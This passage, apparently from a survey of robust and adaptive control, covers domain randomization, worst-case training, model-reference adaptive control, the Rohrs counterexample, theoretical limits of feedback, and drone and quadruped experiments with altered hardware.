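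To remedy this, they multiplied the actuator command by a random factor between 1 − *b* and 1 + *b* during training, and repeated the training 20 times for each of several values of *b* up to 0.4. Stability margins grew with *b*, and so did the control cost. The same trade-off appeared on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, but neither result comes with a proof.

On Doyle's plant, Venkataraman and Seiler found that adding stronger random disturbances to the training made the margins smaller. The force of a gust does not depend on the controller's command, whereas a stronger actuator changes the effect of every command and so changes the feedback loop. Training a drone in stronger wind therefore may not prepare it for a different propeller.

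### Training for a range of plants

Varying the actuator's strength is a simple form of domain randomization. Let θ stand for the plant's parameters and *J*(*K*, θ) for the cost of controller *K* on that plant. Domain randomization looks for the controller with the lowest average cost over a distribution *D* of plants:

*K*(average) = arg min over *K* of E[*J*(*K*, θ)], with θ drawn from *D*

Worst-case training looks for the controller that does best on its own worst plant in a set *G*:

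*K*(worst case) = arg min over *K* of max *J*(*K*, θ), with θ in *G*

There are many choices between the average cost and the worst case. One is entropic risk, (1/*t*) log E[exp(*tJ*)], where *J* is the cost, described in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It approaches the average cost as *t* goes to zero and the worst case as *t* grows.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-state example that shows why a designer might want either method. The plant is *x*(*t*+1) = *ax*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) plus noise, the sensors measure *x* directly, and the designer wants a controller that minimises the average of *x*² + 1,000*u*². The true *a* is 1.05, but the designer's estimate is 1.01. The optimal rule for the estimate is *u* = −0.0424*x*. On the real plant, this rule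 multiplies *x* by about 1.008 at every step, so *x* grows without limit. The 4% error in *a* is enough to make the system unstable. On the plant it was designed for, the same controller would remain stable with the actuator at a quarter of its strength, so a large margin against one kind of change is little evidence of a margin against another.

The table shows both training methods applied to this plant, with *a* drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 1.8. Each controller has the form *u* = −*kx*.

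| Design | Gain *k* | Cost at *a* = 1.05 | Average cost, 0.3 to 1.8 | Worst cost, 0.3 to 1.8 | Unstable from *a* = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for 1.01 | 0.042 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.04 |
| Optimal for 1.05 | 0.106 | 112 | infinite | infinite | 1.11 |
| Domain randomization | 0.88 | 799 | 1,164 | 5,048 | 1.88 |
| Worst-case training | 1.05 | 1,104 | 1,432 | 2,522 | 2.05 |

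Domain randomization gives the lower average cost, and worst-case training halves the worst cost. Both stabilise every plant in the range, because a plant left unstable would have infinite cost and make either objective infinite.

Practical training gives a weaker assurance because it uses a finite sample of plants and trials of limited length, in which a crash reduces the reward by only a finite amount. A policy that crashes on 1% of plants can still have the best average if it does slightly better on the other 99%. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a related problem even in the linear case. With a wide distribution of plants, the controller with the best average might do very badly on plants close to the real one.

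Training may also fail to find the best controller. In their policy-gradient paper, Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the lowest average cost over a sample of plants if the plants are similar enough. The similarity condition is extremely strict, but in their simulations training failed only when no single gain could stabilise all the plants. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) prove that a faster method can keep every sampled plant stable at each update, assuming that some single gain stabilises them all.

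Neither objective includes plants outside the range. The two controllers in the table happen to remain stable a little beyond 1.8, but nothing in their training required it. The range also covers only the parameters the designer chose to vary. If a new sensor delays the measurement by one step, a gain above 1 always makes the oscillations grow. The worst-case controller, which tolerates the highest values of *a* without the delay, therefore becomes unstable for every value of *a*. The controller from domain randomization still stabilises the plant at *a* = 1.05.

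A wider range also worsens performance on the original machine. If *a* lies between 1.01 and 1.09, the worst-case controller's cost at 1.05 is 21% higher than the optimal controller's. For a range of 0.8 to 1.3 it is about 3.5 times as high, and for 0.3 to 1.8 almost ten times. For domain randomization over a narrow distribution, Fujinami and colleagues derived an upper bound on the extra cost that includes a term proportional to the distribution's variance. No fixed gain can cover a range of *a* that is 2 or more wide, because the controller multiplies *x* by *a* − *k* at each step, and this factor must stay between −1 and 1.

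A more selective form of worst-case training can reduce the performance lost to caution. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) train a policy on a collection of simulated plants and give more weight to those on which it currently does worst. Each plant's weight is proportional to exp(−β*h*), where *h* is the policy's predicted reward on that plant. With β at zero, the method samples all plants equally, as in domain randomization, and with a very large β it uses only the worst. A fixed limit keeps the weights from moving too far from equal. A second network estimates how far to shift the predicted outcomes towards bad ones.

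RAPO was tested on a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload on a flexible cable. Training covered payloads of up to 0.25 kg on up to 0.5 m of cable. The harder test used 0.5 kg on a 1 m cable and doubled the range of random forces. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. EPOpt concentrates on the worst fraction of outcomes, and RARL trains against an opponent that disturbs the machine.

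| Training method | Crashes outside the range | Error outside the range (cm) | Error inside the range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO did best outside its training range and lost almost no performance inside it. RARL also trains for bad cases, but it crashed twice as often as domain randomization, so such training was not enough by itself. The crash rates are uncertain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 flights, but 20 flights cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%, and even a method with no crashes in 20 flights could have a true crash rate above 10%. The tracking errors include only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they were. The test shows that RAPO's policy coped with one particular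 machine outside its training range, but not that it would cope with a heavier payload or a longer cable.

### A reversed actuator

Some changes defeat every fixed gain, however carefully someone chooses the training range. Consider the plant

*x*(*t*+1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*)

where *b* is normally +1 but becomes −1 if a mechanic swaps two wires and the actuator pushes the wrong way. Under the rule *u* = −*kx*, each step multiplies *x* by 1.2 − *bk*. If *b* is +1, the plant is stable for *k* between 0.2 and 2.2. If *b* is −1, *k* must lie between −2.2 and −0.2. The two ranges do not overlap, so every gain that stabilises one plant destabilises the other. Domain randomization over both plants has an infinite average cost, and worst-case training has an infinite worst cost.

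Memory can help a controller handle some of these changes. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a plant *x*(*t*+1) = *ax*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) in which *a* may be 1.1 or −1.1. No fixed gain on the current state stabilises the plant in both cases, but a command of −0.21 times the previous state does. The previous state is roughly the current one divided by *a*, so the correction has the right sign in either case.

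They also trained controllers for an inverted pendulum whose mass and length could each vary from 0.5 to 5. The controllers succeeded only when they could use the five most recent states. The current state was enough in the earlier study by Fujinami and colleagues, where both parameters were between 0.75 and 1.25.

A reversed actuator is harder. Fujinami and colleagues point out that no linear controller can handle both directions, even with memory. A short argument shows why this also holds for the plant above. Any linear controller with memory is a ratio of two polynomials, *N*(*z*)/*D*(*z*), and the controlled machine is stable only if all roots of

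(*z* − 1.2)*D*(*z*) + *bN*(*z*)

lie within a distance of 1 from zero. A polynomial with this property and a leading coefficient of 1 is positive at every real *z* above 1. At *z* = 1.2 the first term vanishes, leaving *bN*(1.2). This would have to be positive both for *b* = +1 and for *b* = −1, which is impossible.

The argument does not apply to a nonlinear policy with memory, because it can infer the direction and change its response. Suppose *x* starts at 1 and there is no noise. The policy first assumes that *b* is +1 and commands −1.2. If the assumption is right, *x* becomes 0. If it is wrong, *x* becomes 2.4, which is possible only if *b* is −1. The policy then commands +2.88, which brings *x* to 0 on the next step. A neural network with memory can learn a rule like this in training. Like the drone policy of Eschmann and colleagues, it in effect adapts while its weights stay fixed.

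In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) generalize this reply to plants with finitely many states and commands. They compare the best memory-based policy from domain randomization with a policy designed for the real machine. If the simulator contains a finite number of clearly different plants, the total reward lost over *H* steps grows no faster than the cube of log *H*, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The memory-based policy identifies the machine early and then acts almost optimally.

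The proof requires the real machine to be one of the simulated ones. It also requires that, for every plant, some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other in a limited average time. Chen and colleagues show that without the second condition, the loss can be proportional to *H*, as bad as that of a policy that learns nothing. A machine that can crash violates this condition because no command can return it to its state before the crash.

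Actuator saturation can also make an early mistake permanent. If the command in the reversed-actuator example must stay between −1 and 1, the plant is recoverable only while *x* is between −5 and 5. From *x* = 3.5, a full-strength command in the correct direction brings the state down to 3.2 in one step, but one in the wrong direction pushes it to 5.2, where even the strongest correct command cannot stop the growth. A controller that has not yet identified the actuator's direction can therefore make a recoverable state unrecoverable in the one step it needs to identify it.

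Training can also find a nearly optimal controller without revealing that the plant itself limits performance. In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues studied a plant in which one command pushes two nearly identical states equally, so it has almost no influence on the difference between them. Model-free learning came close to the best possible controller, but even that controller performed poorly, and the training gave no sign that the plant was at fault. A method that first estimated the plant's equations could detect the weak influence. With little data, however, it predicted that some controllers would perform better than any controller could, and many of those were unstable on the real plant.

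## Theory: how much change adaptation can absorb

Adaptive control can handle a wider range of plants than any fixed gain, but it can also fail in new ways. For some plants, theorists have proved that no controller can adapt fast enough.

### Model-reference adaptive control, step by step

Take a plant with a single state *x*, such as a drone's roll rate, and one unknown parameter *a*:

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

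If *a* is positive, *x* grows unless the controller stops it. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard four-part scheme for this plant.

1. The reference model describes the response that the designer wants. Here it is *x*ₘ′ = −2*x*ₘ + *r*, where *r* is the operator's input.
2. The controller commands *u* = *θx* + *r*, where *θ* is an adjustable gain. If *θ* were equal to −2 − *a*, the plant would behave exactly like the model. This ideal value is *θ**.
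3. The tracking error is *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *e*′ = −2*e* + (*θ* − *θ**)*x*.
4. The update law changes the gain according to *θ*′ = −*γxe*, where *γ* sets the speed of adaptation.

The proof that the error disappears uses an "energy" that combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

*V* = *e*² + (*θ* − *θ**)²/*γ*

The tracking error contributes the term 2(*θ* − *θ**)*xe* to the rate of change of *V*, and the update law contributes the same term with a minus sign. The two cancel, leaving *V*′ = −4*e*². Since *V* can't fall below zero, the integral of *e*² over all time is at most a quarter of the initial value of *V*, and *e* must shrink to zero. The controller doesn't use *θ**, which appears only in the proof.

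*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this approach to the 1960s and 1970s. The approach replaced a 1958 update rule that followed the slope of the error and could become unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement.

The energy also limits the error just after a change. If damage shifts *θ** by an amount Δ while the error is zero, the energy jumps to Δ²/*γ*, so the error cannot exceed |Δ|/√*γ*. Faster adaptation lowers this bound, which tempts designers to make *γ* large.

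The error can reach zero without the gain reaching *θ**. Suppose *a* = 1, so that *θ** is −3, and let *γ* = 1, *r* = 0 and the gain start at zero. The quantity *x*² + (*θ* + 1)² stays constant, so the gain ends at −2.41 if *x* starts at 1 and at −4.16 if *x* starts at 3. Both gains stabilise the plant, but the final value depends on the size of the initial disturbance. An operator therefore can't work out the machine's condition from the gain alone.

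### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the designer knows which way the actuator pushes. If someone reverses the actuator in the last example, the plant becomes *x*′ = *x* − *u*, and the two terms in the energy add instead of cancelling. Starting from *x* = 1, the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one unit of time. With no controller, *x* would have reached only 2.7 by then.

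The model must also have the right structure, so that some fixed setting of the gains makes the plant match the reference model. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, if the sensors do not measure the whole state, the designer must also know the order of the plant's equations and how far the output lags behind the command, and the plant must not need ever-growing commands to keep its output small. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a similar list for digital controllers, including knowledge of the exact delay in sampling periods.

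Finally, the plant must receive the command that the controller sends. A saturated actuator breaks this assumption, and the update law then adjusts the gain to correct an error that the saturation caused. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees no longer hold from every starting point when there are limits on state and command, or unmodelled dynamics.

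### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 several groups had proved adaptive controllers stable under assumptions of this kind. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the structure is slightly wrong. Their controller assumed the plant *y*′ = −*y* + 2*u*. In the simulated plant, the command first passed through a lag:

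*v*″ + 30*v*′ + 229*v* = 229*u*

*y*′ = −*y* + 2*v*

The lag dies away about 15 times faster than the plant's own response and does not oscillate noticeably, so a designer might reasonably ignore it. The controller used *u* = *k*ᵣ*r* + *k*ᵧ*y* and adapted both gains to match the model *y*ₘ′ = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*. Without the lag, the ideal gains are 1.5 and −1, and the plant would be stable for any negative *k*ᵧ. With the lag, the plant becomes unstable if *k*ᵧ falls below −17. A fixed controller with the ideal gains would have an ample stability margin.

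Rohrs and colleagues then applied the input *r* = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t*. At this frequency, about 2.6 cycles per second, the lag makes the output swing in the opposite direction to the input. The output and the error oscillate at the same frequency, and the update law multiplies them and adds up the product over time. The product generally has a nonzero average, so the gains drift steadily. As they drift, the oscillation grows, which speeds up the drift. The simulation became unstable within 20 seconds. With a slower input of 8 radians per second, the gains settled.

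A designer can rule out certain inputs, but not disturbances. With *r* held at 2, a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t* in the measured output also made the system unstable. The output showed only a small, steady oscillation for a long time while *k*ᵧ drifted towards its limit.

Even a constant offset of 3 in the measurement was enough. When *r* is zero, the model's output is also zero, so the measured output is the error and the update law becomes *k*ᵧ′ = −*y*². The gain can therefore only become more negative. If it changes slowly compared with the plant, the measured output is about 3/(1 + 2*K*), where *K* is the size of *k*ᵧ. On this estimate, *K* climbs from its starting value of 0.65 to the limit of 17 in about 800 seconds. With a tenth of the offset, this would take a hundred times as long, or about 22 hours. A short test flight would not reveal the problem, but a record of the gains would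 show it developing.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier version under the same title, concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The published paper was milder and accepted using the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for example with a backup controller or other "safety nets".

Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, blamed the input more than the algorithm. A constant input can determine only one combination of two gains. In this example, every pair with *k*ᵣ = 0.5 − *k*ᵧ makes the output settle at exactly *r*. This line includes (1.5, −1) and also (20.5, −20), which is unstable. Both pairs fit a constant input equally well, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line. Åström recommended a slow, sufficiently large oscillation in the input. If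 the operator's input lacks one, the controller can add it or stop adapting, on the principle "don't fit a model to bad data".

### Repairs and their costs

The constant-offset example gives a simple way to compare three repairs. The figures below use the same slow-gain estimate.

| Update law | Where *K* stops | Measured error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | passes 17 and becomes unstable | – |
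| Bound on the gain at 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.09 |
| Leakage at a rate of 0.01 | 5.8 | 0.24 |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

With **bounded parameters**, the controller adapts as before but keeps the gain within a fixed range. Hussain and colleagues proved that this keeps every signal finite for any initial state and any bounded input, as long as the unmodelled dynamics belong to a class that includes the lag in the Rohrs example. They reran that example with a bound of 16.7, adapting only the feedback gain. The gain drifted for 1,377 seconds, reached the boundary region and stayed there. Without the bound, the simulation became unstable. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues extended the method to plants with several states, provided the sensors measure them all.

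To choose the bound, the designer must know enough about the unmodelled dynamics to be sure that the plant is stable at that gain, which is the kind of knowledge that designing a robust controller requires. A bound of 16.7 is only 2% below the limit, so an actuator a few per cent stronger than expected would make the plant unstable at that bound. The theorem guarantees finite signals, but not good tracking. With a constant input of 10, the gain repeatedly left the boundary region and returned to it in a limit cycle.

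**Leakage.** An extra term, −*σθ*, pulls the gain back towards zero or towards a value the designer trusts. It needs no exact bound, but it keeps pulling even when the gain is correct. For the plant *x*′ = *x* + *u* with *γ* = 1 and *σ* = 0.01, the gain must stay below −1 for *x* to shrink. The leak raises it back to −1, and *x* settles at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero.

With a **dead zone**, the controller stops adapting while the error is smaller than a threshold. The designer must know the largest error that disturbances can cause. A threshold below about 0.086 would fail in the offset example, because the gain would reach 17 before the error fell that far. A high threshold is safer, but the controller then ignores any real fault whose effect stays below it.

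L1 adaptive control estimates unknown forces very quickly but passes the correction through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuator. The filter removes corrections that are too fast for the actuator or the unmodelled dynamics. The designer can therefore speed up estimation without speeding up the commands, but the controller cannot correct disturbances that change faster than the filter allows.

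In the limit, the result may hardly be adaptive at all. Write the plant as *x*′ = −2*x* + *u* + *s*, where *s* stands for everything unknown. If the controller estimates *s* instantly and cancels it through a filter of bandwidth *ω*, then with no operator input the command works out as

*u* = −*ωx* − 2*ω* × (accumulated *x*)

This is ordinary proportional-integral control with fixed gains. It may be an excellent controller, but its fixed gains limit which changes it can absorb.

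### Learning needs movement

Controllers can find the true parameters only if the motion is varied enough, a condition called persistent excitation. In every time window of some fixed length, the measured signals must vary in enough independent ways to separate all the unknown parameters. One steady oscillation is enough to separate two.

Variety alone is not enough. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the oscillation destabilising their controller was varied enough by the usual count. But it was at a frequency where the model was wrong, so the controller fitted its gains to the unmodelled lag.

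Better estimates also require larger movements or more time. If a controller estimates an actuator's strength from *N* test pushes of size *A*, and the measurement noise has size *s*, the typical error is about *s*/(*A*√*N*). Halving the error requires making the pushes twice as large or making four times as many. Both are risky on a damaged machine. The crew of El Al flight 1862 could have found their new minimum speed by slowing down until control began to fail, but they had almost no control in reserve.

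Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control". A controller should probe the machine enough to learn how it behaves, but cautiously enough to keep it stable. Too much caution can cause instability later. When the machine moves very little, the controller's gains may drift until the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the information that corrects the gains, and the machine settles until the next burst of oscillation.

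But good control does not always require correct parameters. In *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Li (2026) analysed a controller that refits its whole model to all past data at every step, then picks the command that would hit the target if the model were right. The model can be a neural network. Li proved that the average squared tracking error falls to the noise level, the lowest achievable, even without varied motion. If unmodelled dynamics are small enough, the system stays stable but has some added error.

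The proof assumes that the true parameters lie in a known bounded set. Li gives an example of what can happen without that assumption. Each candidate model predicts a strong inward pull near one particular state and no pull elsewhere. At every step, the controller picks a model that places the pull at the current state, where it has no data yet, and commands an outward push to cancel it. Because the real plant has no such pull there, the state doubles each time, even though every model the controller picks fits all the past data perfectly.

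Li's guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. With *d* parameters, the bound on the average squared prediction error shrinks at best like *T* to the power −2/(*d* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with 10 parameters, and more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many with 1,000. A real network may learn much faster than the bound implies, but the bound is still a reason to adapt few parameters, such as those in the last layer.

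### A growth limit that no controller can beat

Li also assumes that the candidate models' predictions differ by no more than an amount proportional to the size of the state and command. Some such condition is unavoidable, because plants that grow faster can defeat every possible controller. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys these results. The basic example is

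*y*(*t*+1) = *a·y*(*t*)^*b* + *u*(*t*) + noise

where the controller knows the exponent *b* but not the coefficient *a*. Without noise the problem is trivial, since one step reveals *a* and the next command can cancel the growth.

With noise of size about 1, watching the plant move on from *y*(*t*−1) reveals *a* only to within about 1/*y*(*t*−1)^*b*. The controller cancels the growth it expects from *y*(*t*), but the error in *a*, multiplied by *y*(*t*)^*b*, remains. The next state is therefore roughly (*y*(*t*)/*y*(*t*−1))^*b*. With *z* for the logarithm of the state, this becomes

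*z*(*t*+1) = *b*(*z*(*t*) − *z*(*t*−1))

A large state gives a better estimate of *a*, but it also magnifies the remaining error. To see which effect dominates, suppose *z* grows by a factor *λ* at every step. Then *λ*² − *bλ* + *b* = 0, which has real solutions only if *b* is at least 4. Below 4 the solutions are complex, so *z* must eventually decrease. At 4 or above, *z* can keep growing by a constant factor, and the state grows far faster than exponentially.

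The table starts each case from *z* = 1 followed by *z* = 2.

| Exponent *b* | Next values of *z* | Largest state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3, 0 | about 20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5, 5.3, 6.1, 3.1, then negative | about 460 |
| 3.9 | 3.9, 7.4, 13.7, 24.5, … 137, 129, then negative | about 10⁵⁹ |
| 4 | 4, 8, 16, 32, … | no limit |

The theorem behind this rough argument covers every feedback law, including neural networks with unlimited memory. Guo reports that when *b* is 4 or more, any controller leaves some probability that the state diverges. When *b* is below 4, a controller based on least-squares estimates is enough to keep the system stable. That stability may mean little in practice, since in the row for 3.9 the state eventually comes back only after an excursion that no machine could survive.

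### When the form of the growth is also unknown

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, asked what happens if the controller knows neither *a* nor *b*. A single observation can't separate them, because a larger coefficient with a smaller exponent gives the same growth at that one state. The controller needs observations at two different states and must extrapolate to a third. The older observation, from the smaller state, is the less accurate one and limits the prediction. Apart from smaller terms, the recursion becomes

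*z*(*t*+1) = *b*(*z*(*t*) − *z*(*t*−2))

Steady growth by a factor *λ* now requires *b* = *λ*³/(*λ*² − 1), which is smallest at *λ* = √3, where it equals 3√3/2, or about 2.6. For a known exponent, the corresponding expression is *λ*²/(*λ* − 1), whose smallest value is 4. Liu proved that 3√3/2 is the exact threshold. One controller can stabilise all plants with similar coefficients and exponents if the true exponent is below this value, but no single controller can if it is at or above it, however narrow the range.

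The threshold stays at 4 if the exponent belongs to a known finite list. Suppose the exponent is either 3.0 or 3.1 and the coefficient is between 1 and 2. Once the state is well above 2¹⁰ (about 1,000), the two exponents give ranges of growth that don't overlap, even allowing for noise. One observation then identifies the exponent, leaving the coefficient as the only unknown parameter. If the exponent can be anything from 3.0 to 3.1, no observation determines it exactly, and no controller works for every plant in the range.

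A finite list helps less in practice than this contrast suggests. If the choices are 3.00 and 3.01, the ranges separate only above about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Such a plant is still mathematically stabilisable, because its state remains finite.

Extra unknown terms lower the limit too. Guo gives a polynomial test for plants that add several powers of *y*, each with its own unknown coefficient. For two powers *b*₁ > *b*₂, no controller works if *z*³ − *b*₁*z*² + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)*z* + *b*₂ is negative for some *z* between 1 and *b*₁. A controller can handle an unknown cubic term alone, since 3 is less than 4, but not an unknown cubic plus an unknown square, because the polynomial is negative between about 1.62 and 2. As the number of unknown terms grows, the highest tolerable power approaches 1.

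Xie and Guo went further and treated the whole function *f* as unknown in *y*(*t*+1) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *u*(*t*) + noise. They required only that, over large distances, the value of *f* change by at most *L* times the distance. Guo reports that control is possible for every such function if *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, and that at or above this value every controller fails on some function. The successful controller predicts *f* from the nearest state it has already visited. It then steers towards the middle of the range it has explored, so that the next state is likely to be near one it has visited. If *f* depends on the last two states, the impossibility proof applies once *L* reaches about 1.8.

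### How far these limits are from real machines

Most physical forces grow more slowly than the critical powers, 4 and 2.6. Air drag, for example, rises roughly with the square of speed. Liu's physical example is a fluid damper whose force is an unknown power of speed. The limit would matter for this damper only if that power reached about 2.6.

The limits also depend on the time between commands. Liu and Li (2018), in *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-Time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?*, note that controllers acting continuously can stabilise a large class of plants however fast they grow. They also prove that, with random noise, growth has to stay below the fourth power only on some fixed fraction of states, which can be tiny. The noise eventually carries the plant into those states, where the controller can recover.

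For sampled control, Guo gives a more practical condition. Suppose the plant's state, left alone, can grow at a rate of up to *L* times its size, plus a constant, and the controller acts every *h* seconds. Control is possible if *Lh* is below log 4, or about 1.39, and impossible for some such plants if *Lh* exceeds 7.53. If *L* is 5 per second, acting every 0.27 seconds is fast enough, while acting every 1.6 seconds is too slow for some plants. Drone controllers usually act hundreds of times a second, so they are far from this limit unless a fault or a slow communication link delays them.

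A controller can fail under repeated changes even when the plant is linear. Guo considers *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + noise, where *A* jumps between two values with probability *p* at each step and the controller can't detect the jumps. A loose connector could behave like this. Control is possible only if the squared difference between the two values, times *p*(1 − *p*), is less than 1. If the values differ by 3, control fails when *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.87. This limit applies even if the controller is given both values exactly, because it is still uncertain which one applies next.

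On a real machine, actuator saturation usually sets a tighter limit than any of these, because the controller must finish learning before the state becomes unrecoverable. Consider *x*′ = 2*x* + *u* with a limited actuator. If *x* starts at a tenth of the largest recoverable size and the controller applies no useful input while it learns, it has log(10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds. A controller that needs two seconds to find the right gain would lose control of the machine, even if it provably succeeds with an unlimited actuator.

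## Laboratory experiments: trained robots with altered hardware

Robotics researchers have tested whether trained policies can learn about an altered machine before losing control of it. They train a policy in simulation, then alter a real robot by adding weight, weakening a rotor or restricting a leg, and measure how well it still flies or walks. Most of these policies adapt through memory, while their network weights stay fixed.

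### How a policy infers what has changed

If the controller of the 1.0 kg example drone commands 12 N of thrust while the drone is level, the drone accelerates upwards at 2.2 m/s². With a 0.6 kg payload, the same command leaves it accelerating downwards at 2.3 m/s². A record of commands and the motion that followed is enough to tell the two drones apart, but a single reading of position and speed is not. A policy that receives this record can respond differently to each drone, even though nobody has measured the payload.

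In *ROVERFLY*, Kim, Cai and Sreenath (2025) make the same argument in terms of probability. The sensors don't measure some properties of the plant, so several different plants could explain the latest reading. On average, each further command and measurement reduces this uncertainty or leaves it unchanged. Their example is a simulated drone carrying a payload on a cable. Different equations describe the drone's motion when the cable is taut and when it is slack, and no sensor measures which state the cable is in. They gave the policy a short history of states and commands, which replaced the separate logic that conventional designs use to detect the cable's condition and switch controllers.

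Many current methods follow Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues published for legged robots in 2021. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use the same two-stage scheme:

1. In simulation, the policy receives the true physical values, such as the payload, along with the sensor readings. It learns the best response to each combination.
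2. A second network learns to estimate those values from recent readings and commands alone.

On the real robot, where nobody can supply the true values, the policy uses the second network's estimates.

The form of the estimate varies. The network of Li and colleagues outputs physical quantities, namely the extra mass on the robot's trunk and the range and torque limit of each joint. The *MAVEN* network outputs six numbers with no assigned meaning, and its training rewarded numbers that helped predict the drone's next position. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated drone, and then trained one small network to imitate them all. This network has no separate estimator, but it carries 16 numbers from each step to the next, and these came to encode the properties of the drone it was flying.

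Different alterations can produce the same estimate. A drone with 25% more mass and a drone whose motors give 20% less thrust accelerate identically when level. A policy can treat them as the same system, and both can bank equally steeply without losing height. The operator's options differ, however, because a drone can drop a payload in flight but cannot replace worn motors.

### Drones carrying more weight

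*MAVEN* trained a policy to fly through waypoints as fast as possible, using 16 simulated drones with masses between 250 and 500 g. The researchers then flew a real 330 g drone around a course of seven waypoints. They attached a magnetic weight while it hovered, sent it around again, and repeated this with more weight, without landing the drone between flights.

| Mass | Maximum thrust divided by weight | Course time | Top speed |
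|---|---|---|---|
| 330 g | 3.5 | 2.68 s | 7.7 m/s |
| 440 g | 2.6 | 3.22 s | 7.1 m/s |
| 550 g (outside the training range) | 2.1 | 3.52 s | 6.5 m/s |

Each row is a single flight. A heavier drone must fly more slowly under any controller, so the times alone do not show how well the policy adapted. The simulations give a better comparison. On a short simulated course with one sharp turn, the adaptive policy took 2.13 seconds at 550 g, and a policy trained only for that mass took 2.12 seconds, so almost all the time lost in simulation at 550 g came from the weight. A policy trained by domain randomization took 3.07 seconds, and one trained only for 330 g crashed.

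*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* used a much smaller drone, the 31.5 g Crazyflie, and measured how far it strayed from a fixed hovering position. The base policy, trained without disturbances, had a typical error of 7.4 cm with no load, 8.9 cm with 7.5% added mass, 10.1 cm with 15% and 16.0 cm with 25%. Feedback alone therefore compensated fairly well for the smaller loads, and most of the increase in error came with the largest one. The adaptive policy's error stayed between 2.4 and 3.0 cm.

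The adaptive policy used a network to estimate the outside forces and torques on the drone from the last 64 sets of measurements and motor signals. The network estimated the added mass to within about 3 to 7%. The heaviest load weighed 0.077 N, and training had covered forces of up to 0.1 N, so every load was inside the training range. The estimator worked on real hardware, but the experiment did not test it on loads outside that range.

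Some of the improvement over the base policy may have come from integral control rather than from the network. The researchers adjusted the estimator using three short real flights, then added an integral term that accumulates the height error and corrects the estimated vertical force. The base policy takes no force estimate as an input, so it could not benefit from this correction.

A third policy in the study trained under random forces and torques. Even without a load, it oscillated so badly that the researchers judged it unsafe to test with one. They think the policy overreacted to sensor noise. The type of randomization may also have contributed. Venkataraman and Seiler found that random disturbances in training could reduce stability margins, while varying the actuator's strength increased them. In the *MAVEN* study, the domain randomization policy trained on drones with different rotor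 strengths. In simulation, it completed over 96% of courses with up to 45% of one rotor's thrust missing.

A swinging load is harder to estimate because its pull keeps changing. In *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026) hung a 6 g load, 20% of the drone's mass, beneath a Crazyflie drone. At every control step, their method compares the drone's motion with the model's prediction, refits a formula for the unexplained force, and gives the formula's coefficients to the policy as inputs. The typical error was 6.7 cm, compared with 15.2 cm when they stopped the refitting and 7.2 cm for a policy with an RMA-style estimator. In this test, adapting at all mattered much more than the choice of method.

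That RMA-style estimator was trained on disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in each direction. A motionless load of 20% of the drone's mass produces a disturbance of 1.96 m/s², and a swinging load pulls harder at the bottom of its swing. The test therefore probably went slightly beyond the training range, with little effect on the result.

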